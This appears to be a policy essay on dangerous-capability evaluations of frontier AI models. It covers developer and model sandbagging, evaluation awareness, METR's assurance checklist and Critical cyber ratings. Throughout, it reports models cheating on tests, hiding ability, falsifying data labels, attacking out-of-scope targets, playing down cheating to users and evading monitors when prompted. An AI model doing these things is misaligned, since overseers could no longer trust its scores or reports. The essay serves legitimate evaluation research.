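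### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

On November 2, three days before METR published, Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company had not determined that any current model exceeded the threshold and was still assessing the data. After METR published, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that he had reached many of the same conclusions. He said that AI was making the company's research faster, but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

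In a second amendment on November 10, Anthropic said that it had now met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about the direction of the company's research and the second is about a single model.

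The November decision makes the August one harder to defend. If the July policy already counted expected progress, as Cotra's summary indicates, then Anthropic had good reason to expect a factor of two soon, because the estimate was just under two and models were still improving quickly. In August it said only that the factor had not yet been reached. The data had changed by November, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic should have announced a crossing in the summer, but the company could have answered the same question differently by paying more attention to the word "expects".

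Anthropic deserves some credit for making the finding, since it could have continued to point to the uncertainty. The decision was also easier because the policy no longer required a pause. In its first amendment, the company said it had no plan to let Claude design and build later frontier models entirely by itself without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering changing its policy to preserve human control. On December 2, Anthropic still listed the July version as its current policy.

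## Sandbagging by developers and by models

METR and Anthropic disagreed about how to describe an estimate but broadly accepted the measurements behind it. Sandbagging, whether by a developer or by the model, makes the measurements themselves too low.

### How a developer can end up with a low score

A company that gains from a low score has little reason to spend much on elicitation, which takes computing power and skilled engineers that could go toward improving the product. Testers discard any new prompt or scaffold that doesn't help, so extra effort either leaves the measured capability unchanged or raises it, and neither result helps anyone who wants to launch.

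Outsiders may not notice where a company has saved effort, because an ordinary choice, such as the number of attempts a model gets, can greatly change the result. A model that succeeds in 20 percent of single attempts has about an 11 percent chance (0.8^10) of failing ten independent attempts in a row, so it succeeds at least once about 89 percent of the time. If a company sets its threshold at a 50 percent success rate, the same model falls below it with three attempts (49 percent) and crosses it with four (59 percent).

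A company could defend giving the model one attempt at each task or ten. A single attempt resembles what an ordinary customer sees, while ten resemble the work of a patient attacker who can tell when an attempt has succeeded. Extra attempts help a hacker, who usually knows at once whether an exploit has opened a system, much more than a novice who has ten different answers about a laboratory procedure and may not know which is right. The advantage of repeated attempts also compounds over a long task. If an attack has five stages and the model has a 20 percent chance at each, one try per stage completes the attack about once in 3,000 runs, while ten tries per stage complete it 57 percent of the time.

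These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If a model averages 20 percent because it always solves one task in five and never solves the others, it will still score 20 percent with ten attempts. A tester may therefore have a good reason to stop after one attempt, but outsiders need the results for each task to check that reason.

How a developer counts refusals can matter as much. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, with a cut-off of 80 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 65 percent when OpenAI made no adjustment for refusals, and 83.8 percent when it counted each refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI published both figures and compared the higher one with the cut-off, which makes a finding of danger more likely. A company that published only the lower figure could truthfully say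 that its model scored below the cut-off.

The scaffold can make an even larger difference. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold and less than an hour with OpenAI's commercial Codex scaffold, though on a somewhat different set of tasks. METR suspected that OpenAI had built Codex for other kinds of work. OpenAI could have tested the model in its own product and reported the lower figure in good faith.

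Comparing a company's dangerous capability evaluations with its advertising is one way to tell whether a low score reflects weak elicitation or the model's real limits. If the company advertises the model's best result from many attempts with a carefully tuned scaffold, but tests for danger with a single attempt and a plain scaffold, it knew how to get more out of the model and chose not to.

Actively suppressing an ability is more serious. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it than on the road. A developer could similarly train a model to answer correctly only when a hidden trigger is present. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of "developer sandbagging".

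A company can also hold back an ability for good reasons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model and told users each time. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* discusses a further category, frontier AI development, which Anthropic described in the model's safety report. Two days after publishing the report, Anthropic added a note that it described the initial version of those safeguards. Unlike Volkswagen, Anthropic disclosed what it was doing, but a tester who unknowingly triggered a silent safeguard would record the model as weaker than it is.

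### The checklist METR gave OpenAI

An outside tester can at least ask the developer whether it has held anything back. METR did so in its three-week evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) cites OpenAI's answers to a new "assurance checklist" as one of the reasons to trust this result. The answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and its review of the model's reasoning were not misleading.

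The answers covered how capable OpenAI expected GPT-5 to be, what pressures training had put on it, how to elicit its abilities, and what tools and access it had. METR used the checklist again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later and published a summary of OpenAI's answers that makes the purpose of each kind of question clear.

| What METR wanted to exclude | What OpenAI told METR about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
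|---|---|
| Training that made the results misleading | It had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| A jump in the model's own ability to sandbag or tamper | The measured capabilities fitted the trend in training compute, and it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed |
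| Weak elicitation, or contrary evidence inside the company | It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results, and had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically |
| Easy chances for the model to sabotage evidence, safety or security | It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and kept some human oversight of security-critical functions |
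| Unreasonable assumptions in METR's six-month forecast | It shared confidential information about those assumptions |

All of this depended on statements from OpenAI that METR wrote it had "not independently verified" and assumed were true. METR could check a few of them indirectly by comparing the model with earlier ones and reading some of its written reasoning. But it couldn't inspect the training, so it couldn't confirm for itself whether OpenAI had suppressed an ability.

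METR relied on OpenAI's candour for more than the checklist. On November 12, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. If OpenAI had not disclosed the possible bug, METR might have been unable to tell whether any poor results came from a bug or from the model's limited capabilities.

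The wording of the third answer allowed weak elicitation. OpenAI promised to share techniques "known" to improve performance "drastically", but a company that hasn't looked for better techniques doesn't know of any, and a technique that raises a score by 50% might not count as drastic. The checklist guards better against hiding techniques than against failing to look for them. It is still useful because a company that withheld an important technique would have to give a false answer in writing, whereas before it could have said nothing.

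METR also tried to estimate how far off its result could be. It let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens on each attempt, more than it had given any earlier model, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting successful cheating as success instead gave about 3 hours 50 minutes, and making both changes gave about 5 hours 15 minutes.

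These figures were far below 20 hours, METR's rough upper limit for what OpenAI's models might reach in the next six months. METR thought that even 20 hours would be too low for a catastrophe through automated AI research or through models surviving on their own. Sandbagging could therefore have made METR's conclusion wrong only by hiding a great deal of ability. This margin probably protected the conclusion better than OpenAI's assurances did, but it would shrink as models approached dangerous levels of ability.

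### Cheating can move a score either way

By June 2026 the margin had shrunk, and METR's measurement had become much less reliable. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR updated questionnaire answers and more access than before, including a less restricted "railfree" version of the model and its raw reasoning. But METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

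METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a wide 95 percent interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. As its own test became less informative, METR had to depend more on evidence from the company it was assessing.

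Cheating raises a model's score, unlike sandbagging, but if testers mark every cheating attempt as a failure, they may record a model as unable to do something it could have done honestly. In a test of hacking skill, breaking into the test environment may itself demonstrate the ability being tested. A company that wants a low score can choose this strict rule and defend it as good practice.

NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, defines cheating in evaluations by what the evaluator intended to measure, so a model can cheat without breaking any stated rule. Its late 2025 page on the subject gives several examples. METR saw models modify the tests or the scoring code. Scale AI, another outside evaluator, found models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15 percent when it blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks.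 Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more.

But the cheating rate does not rise with every new model. In UK AISI's hacking tests, Sol attempted to cheat in 12 percent of samples, compared with 15 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. In METR's November test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and staff confirmed cheating in 14 of those, about 4 percent of all runs. Each evaluator used its own tasks, so percentages from different evaluators are not comparable.

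OpenAI suggested that Sol's cheating may reflect better instruction following and training meant to make it more persistent. If so, qualities that customers pay for also spoil the test, even though nobody at the company has interfered with it.

### Looking for models that hold back

In 2024, researchers defined sandbagging as strategic underperformance on a capability evaluation. "Strategic" implies that the developer or the model lowers the score for a purpose. Fan and colleagues avoid the word when they define evaluation faking as a model changing its behaviour because it has recognised a test. They argue that a model could learn to do this from training data about people, such as students who guess what an examiner wants, without intending to deceive anyone. The distinction matters less to a tester, since the score is wrong in either case.

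Evaluators have found little sign that models sandbag capability tests of their own accord. METR examined 81 records of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's work that included its reasoning. An AI monitor flagged seven for signs of sandbagging, and staff judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier trial, the monitor had caught 79 percent of artificial examples. When Apollo Research gave Sol an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, Sol's accuracy did not fall. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging.

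All three results are reassuring, but a model that sandbags successfully may leave no traces. METR expected that a model like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise METR's tasks, and it wasn't clear that deliberate underperformance would leave visible evidence. The worry is greater for newer models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. This doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted, but it means that finding nothing suspicious in its reasoning is weaker evidence against sandbagging than it was for GPT-5.

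### Models that recognise a test

A model can hold back only in tests if it can tell when it is being tested. Most experiments on this ability, called evaluation awareness, use safety or alignment tests, which measure what a model chooses to do, rather than capability tests. The results show how easily models recognise tests, but they are only indirect evidence about scores on dangerous capability tests.

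Fan and colleagues gave models harmful requests and measured how often they answered safely, while a second model read their reasoning for signs that they had recognised a test. One of the two sets of requests combined 313 forbidden requests with a role-play trick meant to get around refusals. With no hints, DeepSeek-V3 mentioned a test in 3 percent of cases and answered safely in 55 percent. When the researchers told the model it was in a formal evaluation and described the possible consequences of the result, it mentioned a test in 94 percent of cases and answered safely in 100 percent.

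DeepSeek-R1, however, showed that a model can recognise a test and still behave much as before. The researchers gave it background on safety evaluations, prompted it to consider whether it was in one and showed it records of recent tests. It then recognised the evaluation 92 percent of the time but answered safely only 7 percent of the time, up from 1 percent with no hints. The largest effects in the study came from strong hints that an ordinary test would not include. Without hints, even QwQ-32B, which mentioned tests most often of the 17 models, did so in only 12 percent of cases.

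Newer models need less help to recognize tests. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests from its safety report on Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison 2025). The tests used three extreme scenarios, including one meant to bring out blackmail. The model had shown many clear signs of knowing that they were tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent what it would do in a real emergency. This is evidence against a simple reading of Campbell's law, since the company could have published good results without mentioning those signs.

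How often a model mentions the test depends heavily on the setting. The figures below come from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 report and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Setting | Model | Samples in which the model voiced awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, reported in July 2026 | GPT-5.5 checkpoint | 43% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% |
| Apollo Research, reported in September 2026 | GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
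| | GPT-6 Astra, same effort | 41.1% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| UK AISI, simulated safety research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.2% |
| OpenAI, simulated internal coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |

Apollo's two figures for GPT-5.5 differ widely, so comparisons are reliable only within one round of testing. Even then, a lower rate is hard to interpret, and Apollo pointed out that Sol's could mean either that it was less aware of tests or that its awareness was less visible. Models also misread tests. In one of Apollo's sandbagging assessments, Sol was entirely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70 percent of samples.

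Models probably recognise tests more often than their written output shows. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that patterns of activity inside the model largely distinguished tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

Evaluators disagree about how much this should lower confidence in a good result. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Its main disagreement was over the alignment assessment, which had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened that assessment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5, as assistants in a simulated AI company and found no sabotage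 of safety research. It also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use, since a good result means less if they can.

A model that is aware it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in real use. In UK AISI's simulated hacking tests, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope, and it often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the attacks would be weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. UK AISI didn't yet know whether this was the case, and noted that other models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before causing security incidents.

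### How training to pass can teach a model to recognise the test

When the stakes are high, a developer's efforts to get a good result could teach a model to behave differently in tests. Suppose a model must pass a safety test before a company can release it. The company trains a version, tests it, adjusts the training and tries again until one passes. That version may behave well everywhere, or it may have learned to do so only when a situation looks like a test, and its score would be the same in both cases.

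Suppose that of every 100 versions of a model, two behave well everywhere, six behave well only in tests and 92 fail. Three out of four versions that pass will then have learned only to recognise the test. These numbers are invented, but the danger exists whenever recognising tests is easier to learn than behaving well. A company with nothing at stake could investigate why a version passed, but a launch date gives it a reason not to. The released model can then have a fault similar to that of Volkswagen's cars, whose software was designed to detect emissions tests, even though nobody intended it.

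In its report on Sol, METR found some comfort in the model's open misbehaviour, which suggested that OpenAI could detect worse problems too. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to evade detection. It thought a traditional pre-release test could not check for this, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

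Ten weeks later, OpenAI published results for Astra that fit the pattern METR had described. In one Apollo test, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged 53 percent fewer serious cases of misbehaviour for Astra. But in that replay, Astra's output referred to being in a test more than three times as often as Sol's. Apollo, which had three days with Astra, said the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

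Astra may simply be better behaved. OpenAI had changed its training to improve alignment, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than the other model on tasks where neither mentioned a test. This is the best evidence against the explanation that Astra behaved better because it recognised the tests, though it may have recognised them without writing so. Six days after publishing its report, OpenAI amended it to explain which alignment tests it had built only after training. Astra can't have trained on those tests, but it may still recognise features they share with other tests.

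The evidence from training is thin. OpenAI tracks what it calls metagaming, when a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The rate rose slightly during training for both Sol and Astra, with large differences between datasets for Sol. When a model voices such reasoning in a test, OpenAI advises treating the test like one whose answers have leaked into the training data.

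A slight rise in evaluation awareness could have causes other than pressure to pass safety tests. Developers train these models on huge numbers of graded tasks, most presumably unrelated to danger, and a model could learn to think about graders from ordinary programming exercises. To tell which explanation is right, a company could train two otherwise identical models, select only one by its results on safety tests, and compare how well each recognises new tests. Until someone does this, the link between commercial stakes and evaluation awareness remains plausible but unproven.

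Keeping test tasks hidden from the developer would give it less opportunity to train towards them. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR also proposes to analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

### A "Goodhart regime" and a "Campbell regime"

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) describe mathematically how a model might move from exploiting an evaluation to weakening it. They adapt an economic theory about workers whose employers can measure only part of the job. In their version, an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among many aspects of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them.

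The designer gives each aspect a weight *w* for how much it really matters, and the evaluation gives each aspect it covers a weight *r*. A number λ, between 0 and 1, represents how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if a covered aspect had the weight λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*, and an uncovered one only (1 − λ)*w*. Wang and Huang prove that, if effort has diminishing returns, the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered aspect than the designer would want, and usually puts in less.

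For example, suppose a task has two equally important aspects, *w* and *r* are both 1, and λ is one half. The covered aspect then has a weight of 1 and the uncovered aspect has a weight of one half. If quality grows with the square root of effort, an even split is best for the designer, but the agent puts 80 percent of its effort into the covered aspect.

Wang and Huang use the term "Goodhart regime" for cases where the evaluation stays fixed and the agent adapts to it, so the designer can improve the evaluation by covering more aspects of the agent's work. They argue that this gets harder as agents gain tools, because the number of possible interactions between tools grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of the work it covers falls towards zero.

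In their Campbell regime, the agent spends some of its effort making its work harder to evaluate accurately, so the evaluation covers less and less. They suggest that this begins to benefit the agent above a certain level of capability. Just above that level, a more capable agent might serve its designer worse than a less capable one, because the evaluation loses more in accuracy than the agent gains in ability.

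Wang and Huang state that these claims about the second regime are conjectures. They assume that evaluation coverage stays the same or shrinks as agents become more capable, which they consider plausible but open to dispute. For the capability threshold, they also assume that agents can deliberately invest in degrading an evaluation, and their argument is incomplete because they have not verified one step in general.

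Some recent findings resemble the second regime. UK AISI reported that Sol often described its behavior as cheating in its reasoning but played it down in messages to users, which makes its work harder to judge from the messages alone. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less informative to monitors than Sol's, mostly because it was shorter. This finding fits the idea that evaluation gets harder as models improve, even if they aren't acting strategically. Neither finding shows that a threshold exists or that any model has crossed it.

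The name "Campbell regime" can also mislead, because Campbell wrote about people and institutions with a stake in a number, while Wang and Huang's theory leaves out launch dates, investors and committees. It assumes that the designer wants the evaluation to cover as much as possible. A company that shortens a test or settles for weak elicitation also reduces what the evaluation covers, but in that case the designer benefits from the reduction.

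## When companies rated their own models as dangerous

From May 2025 to November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI several times announced that a new model had a dangerous capability, or that they couldn't rule one out. This suggests that companies don't always do better by reporting that a model is safe. If they did, they would rarely report the opposite before an outsider forced them to.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

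Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which requires stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had needed. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks, including ones about acquiring a virus, and that its behaviour in sessions with experts was more worrying. Some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not come near the threshold, so Anthropic did not apply ASL-3 to it.

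The policy then in force made the finding easier to reach. Anthropic had to apply the higher level unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so the burden of proof was on the claim of safety. After the previous model, it had also decided to prepare the safeguards for its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. A low score on Opus 4 would therefore have saved the company much less than if it had waited for the result before starting work.

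The safeguards did burden Anthropic. It ran additional AI models, called classifiers, that read users' requests and Claude's answers and blocked a narrow range of information about weapons. The classifiers added what Anthropic called "moderate" computing costs and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. The company also used more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model, including a rule that two people must authorise access to it. But Anthropic could exempt vetted customers from some of the blocking, and it could remove the protections if further tests cleared the model. A post published on launch day, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of loosening its promises, which would also make it easier to admit that a model had reached a threshold.

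OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. In its safety report, the company wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI released the product with this rating, which brought extra monitoring and refusals. The company had already prepared for these measures, and a month earlier it had described how it was strengthening its safeguards and security as its models approached the High threshold.

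### The Critical ratings of 2026

OpenAI had much stronger evidence when it confirmed in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, Astra also built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as a hardened browser opened a file.

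*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, reports that Astra succeeded on 39 percent of its Hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. OpenAI could have used the Elite result to avoid the rating. The threshold requires a threat to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI could have argued that a model that fails every Elite challenge can't pose one.

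The rating and the Hugging Face break-in together delayed OpenAI's research and increased its expenses. Its largest training run did not restart until August 28, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company now monitored all public use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost". At first only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities.

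OpenAI still released Astra broadly on September 3, 27 days after it first said it could not rule out the Critical level and two days after it confirmed the rating. On November 17 it released two more Critical models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) notes that both were also High in biology and chemistry, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was High in AI self-improvement. Although a Critical rating had helped to halt training in August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reads like an ordinary product announcement, presenting Sol as a model for "everyday work" and promising lower costs.

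### What the British test confirmed

The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, praised OpenAI for disclosing "facts against its own interest", but objected that Critical was a threshold "on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an outside check on December 1, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that UK AISI spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike UK AISI's earlier networks, it has no deliberate weakness for models to find. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

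| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

UK AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models met the Critical threshold. A model can meet it by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal, and Zero Energy tests something close to that. Sol's failures also fit OpenAI's decision to rate it only High. This agreement is useful because OpenAI was ruling out a Critical rating for Sol.

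The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. UK AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it confirmed only the part of OpenAI's judgment that had cost the company money. OpenAI's decision to release Astra also depended on the claim that its safeguards were sufficient, which Zero Energy did not test.

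### Why an affordable threshold is easier to admit

The cost of safeguards might affect whether a company admits that its model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the company believes there is a probability *p* that the model has crossed it. If the company says so, it must pay *S* for safeguards. If it denies the crossing and is wrong, it loses *L* through an accident, a lawsuit or damaged trust. A company that cared only about money would admit the crossing whenever *S* is less than the expected loss from denying it, *pL*, which means whenever *p* is greater than *S*/*L*.

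Let *L* be 1,000. If the safeguards cost 20, the company should admit the crossing once it estimates a 2 percent chance that the model is dangerous. If the finding would instead block a release worth 600, the company should not admit it until that chance passes 60 percent. The figures are invented, but they lead to the prediction that companies will accept a finding on weak evidence when it costs them little and only on strong evidence when it costs them a lot.

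Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent fit this prediction well. In both cases the company lacked proof, had prepared the safeguards and could still launch the model. Astra fits less well. The evidence was strong by September, as the prediction requires for a finding that would burden the company, but OpenAI had issued its first warning on August 7, based on preliminary results it had interpreted only the night before. It immediately paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls.

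One explanation is that OpenAI took the danger seriously and was willing to accept the burden of a Critical rating. Another is that the burden was smaller than it appeared. OpenAI was already strengthening its isolation and monitoring after the break-in at Hugging Face, so the rating required less extra work. OpenAI's rules also required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards, but this was less disruptive than it sounds because the company announced the new controls together with the finding and let compliant work continue. Those controls were in place by November, so rating two more models Critical would have been an even smaller burden.

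The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also supports the prediction. OpenAI readily accepted the High rating, for which it had safeguards against misuse, and argued only about the safeguard it did not yet have. But none of these cases involved a threshold that would have kept a model off the market indefinitely. Anthropic's old promise to pause came closest to creating one, and the company dropped the promise before any finding triggered it. The prediction that companies resist findings that would block a release indefinitely therefore rests mostly on Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic.

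The pressure that Campbell described remains even when a company can admit that its model has a dangerous capability and still launch it. The launch then depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company judges that too. On OpenAI's tests of cyber requests designed to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent, up from 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and monitoring to catch the rest, and whoever judges whether that is enough may also want to launch.

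### When danger is good publicity

A company might also have reasons to exaggerate a model's danger. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put the Critical rating in the same headline as OpenAI's talk of artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI called the model the best available in fields including cybersecurity. Two months later, the company introduced a version of Astra for vulnerability research (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026), making a specialised product out of the ability that made the model dangerous.

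Danger can also support a case for regulation that large companies could bear more easily than small ones. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the company's own break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, and the services that host and run models, to secure their systems. A company that already pays for constant monitoring would lose little from such rules, while a small host of freely available models might struggle. But a company honestly alarmed by the break-in would probably ask for much the same rules. OpenAI also calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release, which would expose its own claims to more scrutiny.

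These motives don't explain the biological findings. Hospitals and drug companies may want a model that is good at biology, but almost no customer wants one that helps novices make weapons, and the safeguards annoy legitimate researchers. In cybersecurity, defenders need much the same skill as attackers, so a finding that a model is dangerous is also evidence that it would be useful to defenders. If commercial motives bias these ratings, they probably lead companies to understate the danger in biology and may lead them to overstate it in cybersecurity.

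### Leicht's argument about evaluators

Outside evaluators have their own incentives. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that the environment "doubly incentivizes dramatic capability evals". News that a model can do something frightening attracts the media, so evaluators feel pressure to choose tests that might produce frightening results and to promote those results. Developers benefit too, because a frightening result suggests a powerful model. They can encourage such results through the access they grant and the findings they feature in their safety reports.

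Leicht is concerned about which questions evaluators ask and which answers get attention. He does not accuse them of falsifying anything, and he puts much of the blame on the media, politics and commercial interests. He thinks tests of what a model is likely to do in practice suffer most, because a headline is "almost as good with 1% as with 50%". He also fears that alarming results will lose their force if companies release the models anyway. If the models really are dangerous, he argues, evaluators should be demanding that companies stop. If the results only show where the technology is heading, presenting them dramatically will give sceptics a reason to dismiss a more important warning later. He therefore wants evaluators to make a clear recommendation about release after each evaluation, and to state whether their results concern the current model or future ones.

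Coverage of Zero Energy illustrates his point about headlines. Constantin's headline gave GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest time, about five hours, though the median was three times as long. But the institute also reported that Sol had failed every attempt and that the safeguards were off. An organisation that only wanted to cause alarm would have played down both facts.

The best reply to Leicht is that evaluators publish many undramatic findings. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, and Irregular reported that Astra had solved no Elite challenges. Evaluators also have a reason not to alarm the companies they depend on for access. Some dramatic results are also hard to exaggerate. For example, a browser's maintainers can check whether a reported attack on it works.

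Leicht wrote his essay when OpenAI's o1 was recent, and said that worrying results had "absolutely no tangible impact" on releases. The strongest evidence against that premise came in 2026, when a worrying result helped to delay Astra and restrict its use. Developers have less reason to exaggerate danger when the publicity can now come with delays and restrictions. The Astra case doesn't resolve Leicht's complaint about the choice of tests, since a reassuring result on one question can't show that evaluators were right to neglect another.

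### Finding out which way the results lean

The most direct evidence would come from outside testers who repeated a company's evaluations without knowing its results. If companies make honest errors, the outsiders should find more capability than the company about as often as they find less. If the outsiders usually find more, companies tend to underestimate their models' capabilities, and if they usually find less, companies tend to overestimate them. The testers would need as much time, computing power and skill at elicitation as the company's staff, because otherwise they could miss capabilities the company found and make an honest company look alarmist.

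A handful of cases can't show whether companies' ratings are biased. If there were no bias, three independent comparisons would still all point the same way a quarter of the time, and eight would do so one time in 128. Researchers would need a separate series of comparisons for each capability, because a company that understated biological risk and overstated its models' hacking skill could look unbiased on average.

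Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 after launching it under stricter safeguards. Regularly publishing the results of such follow-up tests would also help. Readers could then see how often companies' precautionary ratings had been too high, and compare that with how often a cleared model later turned out to have the capability once somebody found a better way to elicit it.

The work a company must do after rating a model Critical also changes over time, which allows another check. OpenAI had to build many of its controls for Critical models in August 2026, and had them in place by November. If it now rates models Critical on weaker evidence than it required for Astra, the work of building safeguards probably discouraged such ratings before. To test this, outsiders would need to see the evidence for models just below the threshold as well as those above it, and companies have much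 less reason to invite them to examine a model they have already cleared.

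## Outside evaluators: access, money and the right to publish

Outsiders can check a company's evidence only if the company shares it, and a private evaluator usually has no right to test an unreleased model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, says its member companies carry out outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the companies to decide when that is. An evaluator therefore needs permission from the company it may have to criticise.

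### What an evaluator needs from a company

Even a well-funded evaluator needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model, interview its developers or see its training records. In return, the company usually asks for a confidentiality agreement, which gives it some say over what the public learns. The evaluator will need permission again for the next model, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

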